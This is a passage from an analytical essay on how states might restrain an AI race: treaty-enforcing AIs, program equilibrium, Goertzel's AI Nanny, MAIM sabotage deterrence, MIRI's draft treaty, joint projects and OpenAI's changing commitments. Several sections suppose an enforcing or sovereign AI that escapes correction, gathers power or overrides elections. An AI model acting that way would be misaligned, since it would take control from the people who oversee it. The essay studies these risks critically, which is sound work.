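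Once it had no serious rivals, the leader would have less reason to hurry, which is the best argument that it would go slow. But nobody could then make it keep its word, and the permanent totalitarianism that Shulman and Armstrong feared might begin this way. Dictatorships have ended when soldiers refused to fire, when successors disagreed after a ruler's death or when foreign powers intervened. In this case, AI police would obey orders to fire, software could preserve a ruler's policies after the ruler died, and no foreign power would be strong enough to intervene, so the regime could last much longer than any previous one.

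### Machines that enforce a treaty

Rival states might prefer an enforcer that none of them controlled alone. They could build it together, agree on its rules and give it the power to stop violations as well as report them. If nobody could overrule or defeat it, the result would be a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-maker at the highest level that can prevent threats to its position. A singleton doesn't have to govern everything, so states could give it authority over dangerous AI research and keep their own laws, taxes and armies.

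For example, a jointly built AI could issue the renewable chip licences described earlier, each lasting a week, and stop issuing them to a violator. The response time would fall from months to a week at most, and neither country would have to attack the other. But to stop a project that used older, unlicensed chips, the AI would need its own robots or human forces that obeyed its orders.

Both sides would already have to trust the machine to judge correctly and follow the agreed rules, and trust the hardware it ran on. They would need even more confidence in it than in an AI inspector, because people can check an inspector's report before acting on it. In the earlier example, where either of two AI inspectors could raise an alarm, a machine that automatically responded to every alarm with punishment would nearly always punish an innocent party.

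Governments could consent in advance, and would have the most reason to do so while none of them knew who would win the race, because a state confident of winning would gain less by giving up control. Turchin and Denkenberger considered a UN agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would have to act much faster and more strictly than the nuclear agency, so they thought it would amount to a world government designed to contain AI. It might need the authority to use cyber weapons or even nuclear weapons to be effective. They expected almost no support for this unless a spectacular accident happened first, such as an AI system hacking a thousand aircraft and crashing them into nuclear plants.

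A narrow mandate would be only a partial safeguard against abuse. A machine that can stop any country from building AI, whatever that country's army does, could also impose other policies. It might do so without anyone rewriting its rules, if it decided that a hostile election result or a new encryption method threatened its ability to enforce the treaty. Shulman recognised in his 2010 report on whole brain emulation that groups of closely coordinated emulations could help solve global coordination problems but could also increase the risk that human values would be overridden.

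### Programs that read each other's code

AI systems might also be able to bind themselves without an enforcer. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea, called program equilibrium, in 2004. Each player in a game chooses a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before acting.

Take two countries that can either race or hold back. Each gets 2 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma: whatever the other country does, each does better by racing, so both race and get 1. Now suppose that each country submits this program:

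*If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, race.*

Both programs hold back, and each country gets 2. If one country submits a different program, the other will race, so the first can get no more than 1. Neither gains by changing its program alone, which makes mutual restraint a Nash equilibrium. (It isn't the only one, because two programs that always race are also in equilibrium.)

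Punishment takes no time here, because each program's response to cheating is already in its code. But the example would be hard to apply in practice. An exact comparison fails if the programs differ by even a single space. A more flexible program could hold back whenever it could prove that the other would do the same, but nobody knows how to prove this about a neural network with a trillion parameters. Each country would also have to know that the code it read was the code its rival was running.

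The most serious difficulty is that the programs don't bind the governments that run them. A government could run the agreed program while secretly racing elsewhere, or switch the program off and make its own decision. Program equilibrium could therefore make AI negotiators more trustworthy to each other, but governments would still need inspectors to find hidden projects and a way to stop them.

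### The AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a machine that would police the whole world for a limited time. It would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, connect to surveillance systems everywhere and control a vast number of robots. Goertzel gave it these main goals and restrictions:

- It would not change its goals or rapidly increase its own intelligence.
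- It would prevent any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its goals.
- It would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods.
- It would avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them beforehand.
- It would listen to thoughtful people who believed it was misinterpreting its goals.
- It would hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

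The 200 years, an arbitrary figure, would give people time to work out how to create a much more powerful AI safely. In the journal article that followed in 2012, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel also considered a version that would prevent the singularity forever, as one way Chalmers's motivational defeaters might arise.

Goertzel based the proposal on a pessimistic view of ordinary enforcement. He thought nobody could stop technology from advancing, and that small groups would be able to do more and more damage with less money and skill while humans became less able to watch them all. He thought government agencies were already too slow, so he doubted that even Kurzweil's limited form of relinquishment could work without an AI to enforce it. But he considered a permanent limit on new technology undesirable, so the Nanny would eventually leave.

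The argument also requires a Nanny to be much easier to build than a safe superintelligence. Goertzel thought this was common sense, because the Nanny would not have to keep its goals intact while radically redesigning itself. But according to the LessWrong wiki article *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a friendly superintelligence.

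Their objection is convincing. Goertzel described the Nanny as mildly superhuman but also suggested that it might be "as far above humans as humans are above apes". If it misunderstood its goals, people could hardly expect to outwit it. He accepted that it might misunderstand the instruction to listen to criticism too, and argued only that the alternatives could be worse. He expected developers to build AI with explicit goals, as he was trying to do. Today's systems develop their behaviour through training, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can give such a system a particular goal by adjusting its parameters by hand.

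Omohundro had argued that AI systems would seek resources and power. Goertzel thought this applied mainly to systems competing with others of similar strength, whereas the Nanny would have no equals. But resources help achieve many goals even without a competitor, and the Nanny would have explicit instructions to eliminate threats to its work. It would therefore have reason to gather power even without selfish motives.

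Either the most powerful governments would have to agree to install the Nanny, or someone would have to install it without permission. Goertzel found both routes conceivable and expected agreement to become easier as leaders came to understand the dangers. A party that installed it alone would choose its goals, and could leave out the protection for majority opinion or the date by which the Nanny must give up control. Even Goertzel's original list of goals would not protect a minority from treatment that most people accepted.

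### Dewey's ways to end the period of risk

In *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (2015), the researcher Daniel Dewey approached enforcement by asking what would end the danger altogether. He pointed out that if every AI project carries some risk of a disastrous intelligence explosion, humanity's chance of survival falls exponentially until something ends the period of risk. For example, if each project has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving 20 projects is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Reducing the risk to 1 percent per project would raise this to 82 percent, but the chance of surviving 100 projects would be only 37 percent.

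Safer projects can be enough if the improvement continues. If the first project carried a 5 percent risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, humanity would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving any number of them. Enforcement is necessary if some developers never improve, and Dewey thought that many projects might be unable or unwilling to invest enough in controlling their AI. He identified four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the danger:

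- **International coordination** would rely on governments, which have both reasons to reduce the risk and the power to do so. They would have to consent, and their agreement would have to meet the breakout condition.
- **A sovereign AI** would act on its own authority to prevent disaster. Its makers would have to get its goals right, because people might not be able to correct it. Goertzel's Nanny would be one example.
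- **An AI-empowered project** would keep humans in charge and use AI to give them the necessary power. The AI would have to obey them, and they could abuse it.
- **Another decisive technological advantage** would give a project similar power without relying on advanced AI. It would avoid the problem of controlling a superintelligence, but the project's owners would still answer to nobody.

A single project could attempt any of the last three without the rest of the world's consent. Dewey noted that governments might respond by nationalising, regulating or restricting projects, so a good strategy would have to survive their involvement. This is a useful test for the other proposals too. If a private laboratory planned to install a benevolent enforcer, its government might take over the system first and change its goals.

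In his slides *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, Dewey (2014) was cautious about choosing among such plans. He judged that designing and carrying out a complete solution was probably too hard because people lacked information. He preferred gradual work that would give future decision-makers more information, better coordination and better safety techniques. He compared this work to climate science and warned that it could take tens or hundreds of years. His advice is sensible if an intelligence explosion is far away, but it gives little help to a government that expects one within a few years.

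### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence with no supreme enforcer, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each major power would watch the others' AI projects and sabotage any that seemed likely to give its owner dominance. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking one another because each could retaliate.

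Zvi Mowshowitz explains the mechanism in his commentary *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. Large training runs need obvious, expensive data centres, and a single determined rival could disrupt them with cyberattacks, secret agents or, as a last resort, missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this situation already exists, but they want governments to make it more stable by building data centres far from cities, distinguishing acceptable projects from threatening ones and agreeing on limited steps of escalation. AI systems would help with inspections.

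Under the breakout condition, MAIM lets a government act alone, so it can respond quickly and on evidence that would not persuade an international council. MAIM also requires much less consent than a world enforcer does. Nobody has to trust a rival's promise if the rival expects an attack as soon as it cheats.

But Mowshowitz points out that deterrence works only if each state believes that its rivals take superintelligence seriously, that they will act against a project and that their action will either succeed or lead to total war. North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would do enough to stop its nuclear programme. Superintelligence has a much less definite threshold than a nuclear test, so leaders might not recognise that it had been crossed or might prefer to pretend nothing was happening.

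The attacks might also achieve too little. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect well-resourced sabotage to delay a project by at least some months, while Mowshowitz doubts even this and asks what a few months would gain. Suppose each attack sets a project back by three months and a rival can manage one every six months. The project still makes three months of net progress in every six, so two years of work takes about four years. To stop it, the rival would have to attack every three months. Saboteurs inside a laboratory would have fewer opportunities as AI systems took over more of the work, and defenders would improve their security. Stronger attacks would do more damage, but missiles aimed at data centres could start a full-scale war.

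Mowshowitz still thinks governments should have the ability to carry out such a plan. MAIM might well discourage an open attempt at dominance, especially by a state with a few enormous data centres. It is less suited to preventing accidents, because a project that its rivals considered acceptable could still lose control of its AI. If each state kept developing just below the level that would provoke an attack, a small misjudgement by any of them could have very serious consequences. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes extending MAIM with earlier ideas for centralised international control.

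### Graduated responses in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft agreement puts the threat of force inside a treaty. The full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets out a series of steps:

1. A state that suspects a violation informs the accused state and the Executive Council. The accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
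2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the council can order an inspection of the suspected site. The host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and officials from another member state may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up its AI hardware or call for sanctions.
4. As a last resort, states can take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities.

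The deadlines are much shorter than those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to ten days for a reply. If the council decided quickly, inspectors could enter a site about a week after the first complaint. That would be fast enough even for the six-month breakout in the table, if someone became suspicious in time.

The council's decisions must be unanimous, so the United States or China, the two countries that matter most, could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. To get around this, the draft lets any member take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" without the council's permission. The gradual steps could therefore work well against a smaller state, but a dispute between the United States and China might move directly from an unanswered complaint to sanctions or sabotage by one side, and the agreement would then offer little more than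 MAIM.

It does add limits on the use of force. An attack must be necessary and proportionate, and other measures must come first except in an emergency. The attacker must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews each attack afterwards. Another version of these rules, *Article XII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also requires the council to report to a conference of all the members.

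These limits could discourage abuse, but the attacker could veto the review if it had a seat on the council. A government might also break its promise not to retaliate if it considered an attack on its data centres disproportionate. The draft justifies early action as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and many governments would object to treating the training of an AI model as an armed attack.

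MIRI replies that states that understood the danger might attack a superintelligence project whether or not a treaty allowed it. The draft treaty would give them inspections, a way to settle disputes, and sanctions to try first. Its drafters also think that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent and lets them restrict its use.

They cite several precedents. In 1998 a bombing campaign followed Iraq's failure to cooperate with weapons inspectors. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, and in 2010 a computer virus called Stuxnet, reportedly a joint American and Israeli project, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that governments will use force to stop a weapons programme, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The Iranian case also suggests that sabotage may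 need repeating, since those who ordered the 2025 airstrikes still thought them necessary after Stuxnet.

A country can withdraw from a treaty and keep doing what it banned, as North Korea did when it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. MIRI's draft would require 12 months' notice before withdrawal, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, the departing country would have to surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards. A country that wanted to break out would have a strong reason to refuse to give these up, so the draft suggests that American and Chinese officials could install mutual killswitches in advance.

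The draft also needs a way to restrain countries that never join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor might need a couple of years. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could hold back outsiders. Such control is more promising than relying on airstrikes, because a country without enough chips would take longer to break out, giving other governments more time to respond.

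Each country would also have to penalise individuals who did forbidden research, and the drafters suggest that governments might even consider extending the idea of crimes against humanity to cover the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence. They also see a role for incentives. An international centre founded in 1994 gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would be less tempted to help other countries build weapons. AI researchers who lost their jobs under a treaty might need similar help.

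Such powers could also serve an authoritarian government, which might use the rules on AI research to track or imprison its critics. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but think an unrestricted race is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They suggest multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its makers could control it. If it is far away, people would live with the surveillance for decades, and governments would have much longer to find other uses for it.

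## Joint projects and shared benefits

A government might cheat on an AI agreement because it hopes to win the race or because it fears losing. Both motives would be weaker if every country could expect a good share of the benefits whoever finished first, and inspectors would then have fewer determined cheats to catch. Armstrong and colleagues suggested ways to reduce enmity between teams, such as building trust, sharing technology or discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. They thought that teams that coordinated this closely might also agree to be more careful than each would be alone.

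### Which teams should merge

A merger leaves fewer teams in the race and can widen the leader's margin over the next team. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.5, all of them know these figures, and enmity is at its maximum. In the race model, the leader's safety level equals its margin of 0.05, so the risk of disaster is 95 percent. If the top two teams merge, and the merged team is no more capable than the better of them, the margin grows to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 percent. A merger between the two weaker teams would leave the margin at 0.05, or shrink it if they became more capable together.

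The most useful merger therefore needs the consent of the team in front, which seems to have the least reason to share.

### A guaranteed share or a chance of everything

Even a strong contender may prefer to share, for the same reason that people buy insurance. Suppose that two rivals have equal chances of winning benefits worth 100 units and that the loser gets nothing. Suppose also that the value of x units is √x, so each extra unit matters less than the one before. Racing gives each rival an expected value of half of √100, or 5. An equal split gives each √50, or about 7.1. Any guaranteed share above 25 units is better than racing, since √25 is 5.

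The bargain is harder when the chances are unequal. A rival with an 80 percent chance of winning has an expected value of 8 and would want at least 64 units, while the other would accept as few as 4. They could agree on 80 and 20, but not on equal shares. If each believes it has the 80 percent chance, each will demand 64 units, and no division of 100 can satisfy both.

The danger of racing is another reason to share. If the race also had a 50% chance of ending in a disaster that left both rivals with nothing, even a rival certain to win if disaster were avoided would have an expected value of only 5. It would do better with half the benefits of a safe joint project.

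A promise to share could also make the race safer if the teams raced anyway. If the winner had to leave the loser 20 units, losing would be worth half as much as winning, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.5. In the two-team example without information, that is low enough to remove the risk of disaster.

All this assumes that the benefits are like money. Power is harder to divide, and a government that wants above all to be stronger than its rival does as well, on average, from an even gamble as from an equal split. But a government that mainly fears being dominated has a strong reason to choose the split as insurance.

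### Bostrom on collaboration

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that collaboration would reduce haste, allow more investment in safety, make violent conflict less likely, spread the benefits more widely and let teams share ideas about how to control AI. Brian Tomasik replied in *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* that competing teams also withhold insights about capability from each other. Less sharing therefore slows AI progress as well as making AI less safe, so he found the net effect unclear.

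Collaboration could range from rival teams pooling their efforts, to companies merging or investing in one another, to states setting up an international project. Bostrom mentioned CERN, the Human Genome Project and the International Space Station as precedents, but expected a project on superintelligence to need far more secrecy. Its scientists might have to live in isolation and communicate with the outside world through a single supervised channel. A broad collaboration wouldn't need a large staff. In principle, all of humanity could sponsor a project and decide its aims while one scientist did the work.

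Bostrom thought rivals should start collaborating as early as possible, while nobody knows who will win. In the insurance example, both rivals accept equal shares when their chances of winning are even, but a rival that thinks its chance is above about 71 percent will refuse. As the race nears its end, the leader becomes easier to identify and has less reason to collaborate.

It is hard to get governments to sign an agreement before they take superintelligence seriously, and an early joint project might speed up AI. Bostrom therefore suggested starting with a moral norm, the common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Companies could add a windfall clause, promising to share with everyone in the world any profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year.

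Such a promise costs a company almost nothing, because it will almost certainly never earn that much. This makes the clause easy to adopt. But if a company did earn that much, it would be the richest in history and would have its first serious reason to break the promise.

### Building trust before the stakes rise

Tomasik, who first wrote the essay in December 2013, expected governments to take control of AI development because no competent military would leave it in private hands indefinitely. He thought hostility between those governments would encourage them to take risks, use AI as a weapon, and build a narrower set of values into it. Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed an AI that would do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, but Tomasik doubted that a country in a cold war would include its enemy's wishes.

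The essay recommends stronger international institutions, better verification, more trade and less nationalism. If neither Americans nor Chinese cared whose government won, neither country would have a reason to race. Tomasik preferred that talks begin decades before advanced AI was feasible, because governments with time to negotiate would be less likely to panic.

Tomasik was not very optimistic. He cited Ted Greenwood's 1986 finding that no arms control agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and could develop at the time. A friend of Tomasik's also worried that discussing an AI race might start one. Tomasik thought the risk was small, since films had already made the idea of very powerful AI familiar.

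In the Foresight Institute's 2018 white paper, Duettmann and colleagues suggested more practical ways to build trust. They recommended that countries first cooperate on concrete, lower-stakes problems, which would create precedents and working relationships. For example, China was likely to try out zones for fully driverless cars years before the United States, so officials could discuss what the tests showed about liability and safety. Researchers could also agree on shared courses and on benchmarks for measuring progress.

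Even agreeing on common aims might be difficult. The white paper warns that Western negotiators may define "good AI" in terms of human rights, which the Chinese government understands differently. It suggests looking for definitions of the social good that don't depend on individual rights, though many people in democracies would see that as giving up what they most wanted to protect.

Duettmann and colleagues also observed that the International Space Station attracted partners because a joint project can often outspend anyone who stays out. In 2018 they thought a small group might be able to afford AGI on its own, which would make joining a coalition less attractive. Recent AI projects cost so much that a joint project is now more appealing to most countries, but less so to the United States, which already has most of the chips.

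They were cautious about smart contracts, which are agreements written as software that runs on a shared public record. Such a contract could log each party's actions in a way that made tampering evident, but it could not easily cover every situation or impose consequences in the real world.

### What to publish

Sharing discoveries is the simplest form of collaboration, but Bostrom (2017) warned in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that it could make the race closer. Suppose a safety measure would delay the leading project by three months. A leader six months ahead could adopt it and still win, but a leader that had published its methods and was only one month ahead of its rivals would have to choose between adopting it and winning.

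Bostrom distinguished between kinds of openness. Publishing safety techniques and being open about a project's goals seemed beneficial to him. He thought openness in general had mostly good effects in the short term, but that publishing source code and scientific results, and possibly revealing capabilities, could be dangerous around the time advanced AI arrived.

Duettmann and colleagues accepted the race model's finding that publicly known capabilities can increase danger, but they expected that the strongest practical effect of sharing information would be to increase trust. They pointed to compromises such as assessing a paper's risks before publication, or letting outsiders use a system through a central service without giving them a copy.

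These positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because trust depends more on knowing what a rival intends and how careful it is than on having its code. The overlap between safety and capability research makes this harder, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

### How a joint project can fail

A joint project has to give its members' scientists access to its secrets, which makes leaks more likely. A reader of the forum post *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* thought it would be hard or impossible to stop a multilateral project's technology from spreading, and that this alone might be reason enough to reject such a project.

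Members of a joint project can also cheat with less effort than rivals can. Suppose two countries can each do 10 units of research a year. If they pool everything, both have the results of 20. If one secretly holds back 2, the joint project produces 18. The honest country then has 18 while the cheat has 20, and the cheat's lead grows by 2 every year. A small hidden programme is enough to gain a lead because it starts each year with everything the joint project has learned. Even after merging their projects, partners would therefore still need to verify compliance by tracking one another's chips.

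A successful project would also concentrate power in whoever ran it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends detailed plans for handling "internal power grabs" and theft of the trained model. It also proposes special internal auditors and a separate team to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. These precautions are sensible, but auditors can't do much if they report to the people seizing power.

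The hardest problem is that nobody could enforce a promise to share the benefits once the country that made it had a decisive advantage. Duettmann and colleagues observed that a country close to AGI might assure everyone that its system would benefit all humanity, but would find this hard to prove, and its rivals would have a strong incentive to stop it. Partners would be safer if they divided control beforehand, for example by keeping essential parts of the system in different countries so that no government could run it alone. They could also share the benefits as they arrived, so that a partner that stopped sharing early would still need the others.

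### The Baruch Plan

The closest historical test came in June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of nuclear energy. The plan drew on a report by a committee under the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who doubted that inspectors alone could stop countries from making bombs with material diverted from their own nuclear plants.

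An international authority would therefore own or manage all the dangerous facilities, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. This would make inspection much easier, because any enrichment plant under national control would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none could gain an overwhelming advantage by seizing those on its territory. The plan combined a joint project with a verification scheme, and it dealt with dual-use technology better than most of the later proposals for AI.

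The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether controls or disarmament should come first. The United States would dispose of its bombs only after the controls were working, and Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto its own punishment. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted countries to ban the bomb and destroy their stocks first. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which went on to build its own bomb.

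The failure of the 1946 talks on controlling atomic weapons supports Bostrom's point that agreement is easier before anyone knows who will win, because the negotiators already knew that the United States had built the bomb first. The American plan required the Soviet Union to give up its programme while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet plan required the United States to give up its bombs in return for promises. Even after a fair exchange, American scientists would still have known how to build more.

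But an earlier agreement would hardly have been possible, because the Manhattan Project was secret and few governments understood what an atomic bomb could do. Stalin may also have been determined to get one whatever the terms. AI developers at least have the advantage that their race is visible to everyone before anyone has won.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's Charter, first published in April 2018 according to the software developer Willison (2026), committed the laboratory to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

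A laboratory that kept this promise would leave the race near the end, when competition is most dangerous. Duettmann and colleagues praised the promise as a public statement that others could hold OpenAI to, and hoped that other organisations would follow.

Under its promise to help a safety-conscious rival, OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival met that description and how likely the rival was to succeed. It would also have to admit that it was losing. The promise doesn't cover a race in which several careful laboratories are equally close, and it gives the rival no right to demand help. It is best understood as a statement of intent that reduces hostility as long as people believe it.

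By 2026 there was less reason to believe OpenAI's promise. The campaign Not For Private Gain had listed it in its *November update* among the safeguards at stake in OpenAI's corporate restructuring. *Our principles* (Altman, April 2026) set out five principles to guide the company, none of which repeats the promise. Altman expects only that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals here's what's changing* (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

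OpenAI does not seem to have formally withdrawn the Charter, which was still on its website in August. But in its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) described the five principles as the guide to its work. Under another commitment tied to AGI, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison found that this provision appeared to end on 27 April, the day after Altman published the principles.

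### Shared projects in 2025 and 2026

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) is the most detailed recent plan for an international project. It argues that AGI will have mainly commercial uses, so the Manhattan Project and CERN are poor analogies. Its model is Intelsat, a company that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 and that built the first global communications satellite network.

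The philosopher William MacAskill (2026) developed the idea in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*. A small group of democratic countries would found the project, with votes in proportion to their investment and 52 percent for the United States. They would ban the most advanced AI training elsewhere and divide control of the computers and the trained models. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, he attributes most of the gains to a monopoly on developing AGI and to limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. The United States would make the everyday decisions, and other countries would have influence over only a few matters, which makes the plan more feasible and less bureaucratic, according to Forethought.

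That may be the most a leading country would accept, but it would protect the partners only if those few matters included how to share the benefits and who could use the finished system. The plan also doesn't bring the two main rivals into one project. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped to found a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik did no harm, but a rival AGI project would continue the race that the joint project was supposed to end. MacAskill describes the note as unfinished work and has no current plans to continue the research.

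Governments have moved towards discussion more than joint development. In September 2026, Elon Musk called for American and Chinese laboratories to cooperate, but experts thought a sweeping deal between the two countries' presidents was unlikely (Ruberry, 2026, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*). The presidents did agree to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). This agreement is close to the low-stakes start that Duettmann and colleagues recommended, though it comes much later than they or Tomasik had hoped.

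In October, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to speed up science with AI and give researchers more access to advanced computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). The initiative would share some of the benefits of AI without giving other countries any control over AI development.

The idea of merging laboratories has reached the companies. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Altman had discussed three proposals with OpenAI's staff that October. A Chinese account of the meeting, Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), lists them as an international regulator like the nuclear agency, a merger of the main laboratories, and a single company far enough ahead to stop all the others. Altman preferred the regulator and opposed the single company. He also told staff that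 OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while waiting for everyone to agree, which is almost the opposite of the 2018 promise.

Competition law would be a further obstacle to a merger. Tomasik had noted that societies deliberately make companies compete because this usually benefits customers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, likewise says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. One merged laboratory might be more careful than five rivals, but the public would have no alternative if the laboratory abused its position.

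In its statement, OpenAI proposes that laboratories stay separate and accept common limits of the kind its chief scientist had suggested earlier that month. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and argues that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind. But according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal doesn't specify what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. It also doesn't provide for sharing the winner's gains, so a laboratory that fell behind would have as much reason to cheat as before.
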